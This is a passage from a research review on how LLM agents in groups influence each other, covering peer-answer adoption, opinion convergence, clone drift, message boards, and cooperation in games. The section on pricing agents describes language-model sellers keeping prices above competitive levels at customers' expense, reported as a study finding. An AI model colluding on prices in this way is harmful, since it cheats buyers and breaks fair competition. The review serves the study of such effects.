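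The peer's reasoning had more effect than its answer. In Qwen, showing only the peer's answer raised the margin by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8. Showing only the reasoning raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. *Beyond Final Accuracy* reports that seeing the sender's reasoning makes receivers more likely to follow the sender, whether the sender is right or wrong. On medical questions where only the sender was right, the receiver matched the sender's answer 45 times after seeing the answer alone and 93 times after seeing the full text. Where only the receiver was right, matches with the sender's wrong answer rose from 23 to 67.

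Agents that changed their answer often settled on the new one before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they had read their peers' responses and made them answer immediately. When Qwen went on to change its answer, this immediate answer already matched the final one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered without seeing its peers' responses. The gap was smaller for Llama, at 52% and 35%. Readers may therefore learn little from an agent's written reasons about why it changed its answer.

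*Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores how much an agent relies on each source in its context, without blocking anything. For a critic that read eight experts, the expert whose field matched the question scored higher. In a team that used search and file tools, removing the high-scoring evidence lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 15.4%, while removing the low-scoring evidence did not change it. The drop is three questions out of 52, so it is weak evidence that the score measures influence.

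### Ignoring, following and weighing

A receiver should give way when the sender is right and hold firm when the sender is wrong. Let a be the probability that it adopts the sender's answer when only the sender is right, and b the probability that it does so when only the receiver is right. If nothing else changes, the message changes accuracy by

a × P(only the sender is right) − b × P(only the receiver is right).

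A receiver that ignores its peers has a = b = 0, and one that always follows them has a = b = 1 and matches the sender's accuracy. A receiver that evaluates what it reads has a higher a than b.

Suppose the sender and the receiver each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with 20 that only the sender gets right and 20 that only the receiver gets right. A receiver that always keeps its own answer and one that always adopts the sender's both score 60%, although the second changes 40 answers. A receiver that adopts the sender's answer on 80% of the questions only the sender gets right (a = 0.8) and 20% of those only the receiver gets right (b = 0.2) changes 20 answers and scores 72%. In this example, the most responsive receiver isn't the most accurate, and accuracy alone can't distinguish it from one that ignores the sender.

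Gong and colleagues' counts for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD are close to this example, since the sender and the receiver were each right on 58 of 150 questions. Only the sender was right on 17 questions, and the receiver adopted the right answer on 14 of them, so a is 0.82. Only the receiver was right on another 17, and it gave up its answer on 11 of them, so b is 0.65. The receiver was much closer to following than to weighing, and with so few questions, even the difference between a and b could be chance.

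An agent may read the evidence without weighing it. One question was which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It then answered Wang "for consistency". In nearly all of 60 cases where DeepSeek or Kimi gave up a right answer, the model cited relevant evidence.

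Agents take a sender's reliability into account when the prompt describes it. Batra and colleagues found that describing a peer's track record as strong rather than poor changed the adoption margin by 0.56 in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public changed it by only 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79, respectively. It is sensible to give track record more weight than status, but an agent that relies on track record will still occasionally adopt a wrong answer from a reliable sender.

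Telling agents to be more careful has had mixed results. A note that the evidence takes precedence over the message barely helped GPT-4o-mini, which still gave up 16 of its 64 right answers. Zhu told executors to treat recommendations as evidence without authority, and violations fell by 9.4 points, but success on tasks where the action was allowed fell by 17.7 points, so the instruction made the executors ignore good advice as well as bad. Telling them to check the prerequisites first did less harm, lowering both violations and success on those tasks by 8.9 points.

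The receiver's own confidence may be a better guide. Li and colleagues built a system that skips the helper's message when the receiver is already confident. In four settings where messages improved accuracy, it skipped 59% to 80% of them on new questions and kept an estimated 76% to 95% of the improvement. This works less well when the receiver is confident but wrong, because it never gets the message that could correct it.

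An agent can also benefit from a message whose conclusion is wrong. When Kimi was the sender on MuSiQue, its wrong messages raised the receiver's score by 19.1 points on 69 questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. Gong and colleagues examined 22 questions on which such messages helped. In 86% of them, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiver picked it out instead of adopting Kimi's conclusion. But on 18 questions that the receiver could answer alone, Kimi's wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points.

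## Comparing agents that interact with agents that work alone

Replaying a decision tests one message at one moment. To find out what a whole conversation did, researchers can run the same agents twice, once with access to each other and once without, and subtract:

Effect of interaction = (end − start, together) − (end − start, alone).

"Start" and "end" are values of whatever the researcher measures, such as the spread of opinions or the score on a task. The run without access is the solo reference, which is needed because agents also change when they only reread their own output.

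Suppose four agents rate a plan to pave part of a community garden, from −1 (against) to +1 (for). Two start at −1 and two at +1, so the variance is 1. After ten rounds of discussion, all four are at +1 and the variance is 0. If they instead spend the ten rounds alone, they end at −1, 0, 0 and +1, and the variance is 0.5. The variance fell by 1 with discussion and by 0.5 without it, so discussion accounts for only half of the group's drop.

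For some measures, the fair comparison for a group of interacting agents is the pooled output of agents that worked separately, with the same total number of turns, rather than the output of one agent. Suppose five agents brainstorm together and list 25 different ideas, while one agent alone lists 12. The discussion seems to have helped, but five agents working separately might list 40 different ideas in total.

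In a third variant, researchers restart the whole group several times from the same starting state, with no solo run, to see which outcomes recur and which happened by chance in a single run.

### Opinions in groups and alone

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave each of 25 agents a role, such as nurse or retiree, and an opinion on abortion, climate policy, immigration or a country's political direction. Each side of an issue started with the same number of agents. All agents in a run used the same small open model, either Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. For ten rounds, each agent wrote two or three sentences after reading what it and others had written in the previous round. In one network, every agent read all 24 others. In two sparser networks, a ring with a few shortcuts and a pair of loosely linked communities, agents read six or seven others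 on average. In the solo runs, agents read only their own text from the previous round. Matched runs had identical first rounds.

Another model then placed each text on a seven-step scale from −1 to +1. Its label matched a human annotator's for 62% of a sample and was within one step for 92.5%.

| | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
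| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |
| Ring with shortcuts | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two communities | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |

In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variance than the same agents working alone. The average difference was 0.212 (95% interval 0.166 to 0.260).

The 44% is the fall in the variance of the 25 opinions between rounds 1 and 10, averaged over 36 solo runs. Nearly all of the fall came between rounds 1 and 2. The average variance was 0.315 in round 2 and then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33. The round 1 prompt included instructions for agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, and for those with strong opinions to "make no concessions to the other side". Later prompts left out these instructions, so part of the fall may only be agents toning down their language.

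By round 2, the groups' variance had gone through 62% of its total fall when everyone read everyone, 69% in the ring and 67% in the two communities. Fadel and colleagues cite these figures as a reason to collect agents' judgments before they read each other. The advice is sensible, but the figures are weak support for it, because most of the same early fall also happens when agents work alone. The percentages imply that the groups' variance fell by about 0.28 to 0.32 by round 2, compared with 0.26 for agents alone. Only about 15% to 27% of the groups' extra fall, beyond that of agents alone, had happened by then, so most of the effect of interaction came later.

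Discussion also made opinions more extreme. Their average distance from neutral started at 0.70 and rose to 0.78 in the groups, but fell to 0.60 in the solo runs. In 53 group runs, all agents that still held an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of these every agent ended at the same extreme. Agents that only averaged what they read would have ended near neutral.

In the most effective of three attempts to preserve disagreement, each agent answered twice, with the arguments in a different order, and changed its opinion only if both answers moved the same way. Together with some other changes, this doubled the average final variance from 0.113 to 0.226. But as Fadel and colleagues note, such methods may keep opinions apart only by making agents less responsive.

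### Copies that talk and copies that write alone

Researchers often run many copies of one model and treat each as a separate test of that model. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) examined whether this is still valid after the copies have talked to each other. They ran eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions and settings. Half received a private brief that favored one set of spending priorities, and the other half received one that favored a different set. Within two separate groups of four, the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. The budget was for community grants in the Greenfield scenario and for a company's adoption of AI in the Riverton scenario.

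Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with budgets. The questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5, and a copy's drift is the sum of its changes:

Drift = Σ |score after − score before|.

| Condition | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Briefs and 30 rounds of writing alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefs and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

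The paper mainly compares the conversation condition with the briefs-only condition. Answers drifted more with conversation, by 0.917 in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait. However, the briefs-only copies did nothing between the two questionnaires. The copies that wrote alone are a better comparison because they made as many model calls as the conversing copies and saved memories in the same way. They showed about three-quarters of the extra drift, and the remaining differences, 0.230 and 0.200, were not significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The experiment therefore shows that 30 rounds of activity change the copies' answers, but not that conversation changes them more than writing alone does. With eight runs against five in each scenario, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

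Zheng and colleagues compare each copy with its own earlier answers, so a high drift score also doesn't mean that the copies drifted together. Extraversion and neuroticism did rise in all eight Greenfield runs with conversation, and agreeableness fell in all eight Riverton runs. But the topic could produce such a shift in every run without any copy affecting another.

The wording of the copies' opinions is better evidence. Every five rounds, the copies stated their current view of the budget, and those that talked grew more like their partners, at least in vocabulary. Word overlap within groups, minus overlap between groups, rose from 0.059 in round 5 to 0.087 in round 30 in Greenfield, and from 0.040 to 0.067 in Riverton. Among copies that wrote alone, this difference fell from 0.026 to 0.024 in Greenfield and from 0.020 to 0.004 in Riverton.

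The main contrast varied widely between models:

| Model | Runs with and without conversation | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3 and 3 | +3.17 | +3.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 and 5 | +1.65 | +1.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 and 3 | +0.94 | +1.21 |
| Qwen3-122B | 8 and 5 | +0.92 | +0.91 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8 and 5 | +0.53 | +1.13 |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 8 and 5 | +0.63 | +0.84 |
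| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 and 3 | +0.29 | −0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 8 and 5 | +0.11 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 and 5 | +0.11 | 0.00 |

The GLM result is uninformative because the model's answers to identical prompts varied almost as much as random answers would. Only Qwen3-122B was also tested writing alone, so it is unknown how much of the other models' drift required a partner.

### How many observations a group is worth

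When agents in the same run resemble each other more than agents in different runs, each one adds less information than an independent agent would. The usual correction is

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of agents, m is the number in each run, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of all variation that lies between runs. If ρ is 0, every agent counts in full. If ρ is 1, each run counts once. Even a small ρ matters in a large group. With ρ = 0.05, one simulated society of 1,000 agents is worth about 20 independent agents.

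Zheng and colleagues' estimates don't show that interaction made the copies' drift scores dependent. In the conversation conditions, ρ was −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton. The strongest dependence they report was in Greenfield's briefs-only condition, where no agent interacted with another. There, 40 agents were worth only 21 independent ones, so treating them as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of 1.91.

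The rule that each interacting population counts as one observation is still right. Five to eight runs give only a rough estimate of ρ, and a single run gives none. However, the rule means that researchers need more runs to get strong evidence. If they compare three runs with conversation to three without, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, however many agents each run has.

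### Thirteen models and a message board

The same subtraction can show whether communication helps agents do a task. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy worked in a private folder and could test each function on only eight inputs. All five had the same functions, but they were not told this in the prompt. A perfect prediction scored 1, and always answering zero scored about 0.5.

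In half of the runs, one extra sentence in the prompt announced a shared message board. It did not mention other agents or tell the copy to use the board. Nine of the 13 models posted messages:

| Model | Score alone | Messages per run | Gain with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
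| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.019 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |

GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never posted. Their score changes ranged from −0.021 to +0.014, so the announcement alone probably makes little difference.

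Only Argon, Sol and Astra gained substantially from interacting. Fable's copies posted about one message each, usually a summary after finishing, but only 4% of the copies read a message from another copy. Argon's copies sometimes organized the work before it started. In one run, a copy asked the others to "HOLD your queries", and they waited for its first results and then divided up the remaining tests. In an Astra run on the same functions, the copies didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight tests per function.

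Another experiment varied how many functions the copies shared. With 16 tests per function, Sol's copies posted about equally often before first reading a message, 3.4 times per run when they shared no functions and 3.6 times when they shared all eight. After reading one, they posted 7.7 times when they shared none and 31.8 times when they shared all eight. This is good evidence that the copies responded to each other, because sharing functions affected how often they posted only once they could discover the overlap from the messages.

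Eichhorn and colleagues also replaced the board with a file in a shared folder that the prompt never mentioned. The file contained a fictitious agent's request for data. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests per function. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the request and none replied. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to communicate.

### One world run ten times

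Moltbook, where researchers found little sign of lasting influence, has only one history to study. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a small social world ten times from the same starting state. Its 50 agents all used Qwen3.5-122B and had fixed personas, growing memories and no task. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The ten runs differed only because of random word choices and the timing differences these caused.

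Two agents counted as having a sustained tie if they were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. An average world had about 81 such ties among 1,225 possible pairs. Some would recur by chance, especially among sociable agents, so Alisch and colleagues built a null model that keeps each agent's number of partners but randomizes who they are. The model repeatedly takes two ties, such as Ana–Ben and Cem–Dua, and swaps the partners to make Ana–Dua and Cem–Ben.

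| Worlds in which the pair formed a tie | Pairs observed | Pairs expected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 549.1 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2.2 |

The 23 pairs that formed ties in four or more worlds are clearly more than chance would produce, but they are a small minority. Of all pairs that formed a tie, 68% did so in only one world. In ten worlds with Llama 4 Scout, no pair formed ties in as many as four, although the null model predicted 1.9 such pairs. Three other sets of personas also showed no excess, but each had only five worlds, so an excess could hardly have appeared.

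A recurring tie must come from something in the starting state, so it is weak evidence that the agents respond to each other. Two agents whose personas lead them to the same subjects may keep meeting regardless of what either one writes. Reading another agent's post also counts as contact, so a tie can form even if only one of the two pays attention to the other.

Restarting a world with one change is a better test. Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents but kept their names and personas. When the world continued unchanged, an agent called Mary sent her partner Leonard 574 messages within a day. After the swap, she sent none to Leonard's account and 30 to the account that now had his memories. Mary's behavior therefore depended on what the other agents did, though this is one case observed for one day.

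### Debates with characteristic endings

Conversations between copies of one model tend to end in ways typical of that model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent in favor and one against. They converted each reply into an embedding and removed what was common to its topic. When both agents were copies of the same model, the final replies clustered by model. The clusters were similar in other runs with different random draws and without assigned sides.

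When two copies of a model debate, they read each other's messages, so the debate can't serve as a baseline for an agent working alone. The model might reach the same ending by continuing its own text for 20 turns, in which case the partner would be irrelevant to the outcome.

When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the endings each reached with its own copy. To measure who moved, Ko and Geiping compute model A's pull toward partner B:

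Pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖²,

where a and b are the endings each model reaches with its own copy, m is A's ending in the debate with B, and the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. A pull of 0 means no movement toward B's usual ending, and 1 means movement all the way. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

However, chance alone can produce a positive pull. Suppose A's debate with its own copy happens to end at (0, 4), B's ends at (10, 0), and A's debate with B ends at A's usual point, (0, 0). B had no influence, but the pull is 16/116, or 0.14. This problem could be large here because the models also moved sideways by about 80% of the distance between the two endings. Scoring a second debate between A and its own copy the same way would show how much pull to expect without B.

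The models' style gives a more direct comparison. Haiku comments on the conversation itself more than the other models do, and its partners did so more often when talking to Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves.

### What the difference leaves open

A difference between whole runs shows that access to other agents changed the outcome. Like a closed-loop replay, it doesn't show who responded to whom. It also doesn't show whether an agent in a discussion responded to an argument, to the number of agents on one side, or merely to the extra text in its context. Argon's scores don't show how much of the board's effect on them came from shared data, advice or dividing up the tests. Eichhorn and colleagues recorded what the copies posted and read, but not whether they used what they read.

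Showing agents recorded messages could separate some of these channels. Suppose the variance of a group's opinions falls by 0.25 when its agents work alone, 0.30 when they read recorded messages on an unrelated topic, 0.42 when they read recorded messages on the right topic, and 0.48 when they talk to each other. Extra text then accounts for 0.05 of the drop, relevant content for another 0.12, and live partners, whose messages can change in response to the agent's own, for the last 0.06. None of these studies included a condition with recorded messages.

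Opposite changes can also cancel out, as they did in the average effect of messages on accuracy. If one supporter and one opponent of the paving plan switch sides, the variance stays at 1 even though two agents changed their minds. Comparing each agent with its solo run would reveal these changes, but only if agents rarely change sides when they run alone.

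## What low responsiveness means for claims of emergent cooperation

When agents in a group keep cooperating, researchers often call the cooperation emergent, meaning that it arose from the agents' interaction and not from a fixed habit each agent already had. If so, at least some of the agents would have cooperated less if the others had behaved differently.

A cooperative record can have other origins. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever its partner does. A conditional cooperator cooperates more often after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Copies of one model may also agree because their shared training leads them to reason alike about the game, so that they start and stop cooperating in the same rounds without reacting to each other.

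### Adding a partner that defects

Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Two unconditional cooperators will cooperate in every round, and so will two tit-for-tat players. Their records are identical, and the mutual information between the agents' moves is zero in both. The pairs separate once a program that always defects takes the place of one agent:

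| Agent | Cooperates with its own copy | Cooperates with the defector | Agent's points against the defector | Defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 10 of 10 rounds | 10 of 10 rounds | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Cooperates until round 8, then defects | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 42 |

In the last row, the two copies agree because of their shared training. Both may have learned that cooperation is less rewarding near the end of a game. Their moves have a mutual information of 0.72 bits, compared with zero for the tit-for-tat players, although only the tit-for-tat players would react to a defection. The test shows this because the agent cooperates with a defector for eight rounds and then stops on schedule.

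Several recent experiments use scripted partners. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model plays 30 rounds against one of five fixed strategies, including always cooperating, always defecting and choosing at random, and the prompt never reveals which. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) has agents play against four fixed strategies and against identically configured agents.

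Against a partner that always defects, an agent that drifts into defection as its context fills up would look like one that retaliates. Games against a partner that always cooperates are also needed to tell the two apart, since the drift would appear there too.

### Cooperation after cooperation and after defection

The usual measure of conditional cooperation is the contrast

P(C after C) − P(C after D),

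the agent's rate of cooperation after its partner cooperated minus its rate after its partner defected. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an unconditional cooperator, provided that the partner does both. If the partner never defects, the second term is undefined.

A comparison of how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected should hold the agent's own last action fixed. Suppose an agent repeats its own last move 90% of the time and ignores its partner, but a shared prompt makes the two agents' moves match in 80% of rounds, and each agent cooperates half the time. The agent then cooperates 74% of the time after its partner cooperated (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% of the time after its partner defected. The contrast of 0.48 is due entirely to habit. In rounds after the agent itself cooperated, it cooperates 90% of the time whatever its partner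 did, so the contrast is 0.

*SODE* (2026) builds this into its "conditional cooperation drop",

P(C after CC) − P(C after CD),

where the first letter is the agent's own last move and the second is its partner's. A low value means that the agent goes on cooperating with a partner that has just exploited it, or that it seldom cooperates in either case.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses all four combinations of last moves to separate reciprocity, the effect of the partner's last move, from persistence, the effect of the agent's own. Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time after CC, 70% after CD, 40% after DC and 20% after DD, with the agent's own move listed first. Changing the partner's move from defection to cooperation adds 20 percentage points, so reciprocity is 0.2. The same change in the agent's own move adds 50, so persistence is 0.5.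 The agent cooperates more often after CD than after DC because persistence exceeds reciprocity by 0.3, so comparing only those two cases could wrongly suggest that it rewards defection. In the paper's data, the models' own last moves had a stronger effect than their partners' did. *CoopEval* (2026) charts how often models choose each action after each action by a co-player but doesn't separate the results by the model's own last action, so persistence may explain part of the pattern.

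A common cause can produce a contrast even when the agent's own last action is held fixed. In the two-prompt example from the section on mutual information, the agents never saw each other's choices. An agent still cooperates 89% of the time after rounds in which both cooperated, and 50% of the time after rounds in which only that agent cooperated. This contrast of 0.39 arises because the agents are more likely to have the cooperative prompt when both cooperated.

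A scripted partner that chooses at random avoids this problem, since nothing else in the game affects its moves. However, it also gives the agent no reason to reciprocate. A shrewd agent would notice that cooperating never makes the partner more cooperative, defect throughout, and get a contrast of 0. *SODE* therefore also compares how much an agent cooperates with generous partners and with extortionate ones.

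### Agents and people on the same network

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) repeated a 2012 Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with language model agents in place of people. Each player chose one move per round and played it against all its neighbors on a network. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbors each on average, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbors each. Before each choice, agents saw their own and their neighbors' last choices and earnings. The prompt told them that their neighbors were human.

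The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the lattice, and cooperation varied widely between models under identical rules. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human level, so they used it for the rest of the study. Its cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as people's had, and its correlation with the human curve was about 0.6 on both networks. It matched people this well partly because the researchers chose the closest of nine models.

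Individual agents resembled people less. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated and, in brackets, the standard deviation between players:

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| 604 players | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, new neighbors every round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| 604 players, new neighbors every round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

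Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also ranked people and agents from least to most cooperative and averaged the gap in cooperation between those of equal rank. On the lattice, the gap was 10.1 percentage points. A null model in which every player flipped the same biased coin came closer to the human data, with a gap of 8.5 points, and did better in two of the other three conditions. The coin had an advantage because its bias was set to match the human average.

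The study measured conditional cooperation by plotting how often players cooperated against the share of their neighbors that had just cooperated, with separate curves for players that had themselves cooperated or defected. The agents' cooperation did vary with their neighbors' behavior, often more steeply than people's, but it followed a different rule. On the lattice, the agents' cooperation rate typically differed from the human rate by 40 points after a player had cooperated and by 24 points after it had defected. After defection, the slope also ran in the opposite direction.

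These curves pool all rounds, so the early fall in cooperation may make the agents look more responsive than they were. Comparing players within the same round would remove this effect.

The researchers then replaced some of the agents with players that chose at random. As the share of random players on the lattice rose from 0% to 90%, the difference from the human rule after cooperation fell steadily, from 40 points to 3.5. Random players respond to no one, so a population can come close to this part of the human rule even if hardly any of its members follow a rule.

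### Seeing more of what others did

If cooperation depends on agents responding to each other, it should change when they can see more of each other's behavior. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested this with ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in six games of 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The researchers then added up to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions.

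To measure response, they predicted the change in an agent's action from the last actions of the peers it could see, those of the peers it couldn't see, and its own last action. The agents did not choose whom they saw, so homophily, which complicates the Moltbook data, can't explain the results. The table gives the coefficient for visible peers and the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less:

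| Game | Response to visible peers | Payoff with no links | Payoff with all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option | 0.16 | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that add up to a target | 0.49 | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.66 | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 0.38 | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 0.49 | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | −0.10 | 192 | 125 |

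More information helped in the first two games, made no significant difference in Stag Hunt, and hurt in the last three. In the public goods game, each agent can give up to 20 tokens to a shared pool. Each token given returns 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the giver. Judging from the payoffs, agents gave an average of about 13 tokens per round with no links between them and about 6 with every link in place. They responded to each other by copying low contributions, so cooperation was highest when they couldn't see what any other individual had done.

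In this best case, which Ilami and Heydari describe as having no information at all, the agents still saw the pool's total and could respond to it. The prompt also told every agent that all of them end up better off when contributions are high. This common cause may explain much of the 13 tokens.

In the bar game, an agent benefits from going only if fewer than seven of the ten agents go. Ilami and Heydari interpret the coefficient of −0.10 for visible peers as avoidance, but the coefficient for peers the agent couldn't see was −0.46. Agents reacted to peers they couldn't see because all agents learned the total attendance. Seeing a particular peer go to the bar thus seems to have weakened the avoidance, which would make this another case of imitation.

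The pattern across games comes from one small model, and other models may spread generosity instead. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also finds that more information can hurt. It varied how many past rounds agents could see, from 0 to 80, and reports that longer recall eroded their intention to cooperate. The setting with no past rounds is a useful baseline for any such study, because agents that can't see their partner's past moves can't respond to them, and any cooperation must come from the model or the prompt.

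### Prices that stay high

Sellers that keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. In the standard economic account, they do so because a price cut would provoke a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) follows *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) in applying this account to language model agents.

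Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and kept notes for itself. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and another mentioned that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, and were higher with the profit prompt. In 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

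To test whether the GPT-4 agents responded to each other, they fitted

price = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price,

with a separate constant for each seller and run. With the profit prompt, γ was 0.484 and δ was 0.103. With the other prompt, γ was 0.280 and δ was 0.022, which was not significant at the 5% level. Fish and colleagues describe the positive δ as consistent with a scheme of reward and punishment.

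Ordinary competition would also produce a positive δ. In their demand model, a seller that cared only about the current period would lower its price by about 4 cents if its rival's price fell by 10 cents. With the profit prompt, the agents lowered theirs by about 1 cent. They may have been responding to each other, but so weakly that it is hard to call the response a punishment. Prices that drift together within a run could also make δ positive.

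An experiment that gave the two sellers different prompts is a better test of response. Facing a rival with the other prompt is the pricing equivalent of facing a partner that defects. Agents with the profit prompt set lower prices against this rival than against one with their own prompt, so their prices depended on the rival. They still charged more than the rival and earned less, so the rival could exploit their restraint.

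Fish and colleagues also edited agents' notes and reran the decisions. Notes about avoiding price wars raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and notes about undercutting lowered them by about as much. An agent's expectations about its rival can therefore affect its price. This doesn't show that the agent would retaliate against an actual price cut. One could test that by changing the rival's last price in a saved context.

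Prices can stay high even when sellers don't look at each other's prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired two copies of a simple learning program in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Each copy considered only its own profits, yet prices stayed near the maximum. Language model agents could also keep prices high when they read the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a single price each period. Agents that worked from summaries of their own results and chose a range of prices for 25 periods at a time moved toward competitive prices. Seeing the rival's prices may explain this difference, but the two setups differed in several other ways.

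### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of cooperation in groups of language model agents. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so the lake refills completely every month if each agent catches 10 tons. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for grazing and pollution. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never did.

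*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) counts a simulation as cooperative if the agents harvest without using up the resource. By this definition, five agents that never communicate but all calculate the 10-ton limit correctly are cooperating. The definition is reasonable for judging whether the lake survives, but it doesn't require any agent to respond to another.

Piatti and colleagues have evidence that interaction mattered. When they removed the discussions, agents in the four best models overused the resource by 22% more. Models that chose a harvest in isolation picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. But the discussions may have helped mainly by letting one agent tell the others how much to harvest. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone exceeded the limit prolonged survival by four months on average, without changing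 how the agents interacted.

They also added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a way of sharing. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. Survival is also the wrong measure of response here, because a greedy newcomer depletes the lake even if the others ignore it. The other four agents' catches would be more informative, since they would rise after a greedy month if the agents retaliated and fall if they protected the lake. In one run, the newcomer reduced its catch after discussions with the group, which is a clearer sign of response but comes from a single run.

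Researchers still use GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends it to groups that govern themselves.

### What unresponsive cooperation is good for

Cooperation can be very useful even when it ignores the partner. If one company runs all the agents in a warehouse, it may prefer agents that always share the loading dock to agents that share only with those that have shared with them. Unconditional cooperators also return to mutual cooperation immediately after an accidental defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two will take turns defecting and earn an average of 2.5 points per round instead of 3. In the earlier example of two agents that retaliated out of step, both ended up defecting permanently.

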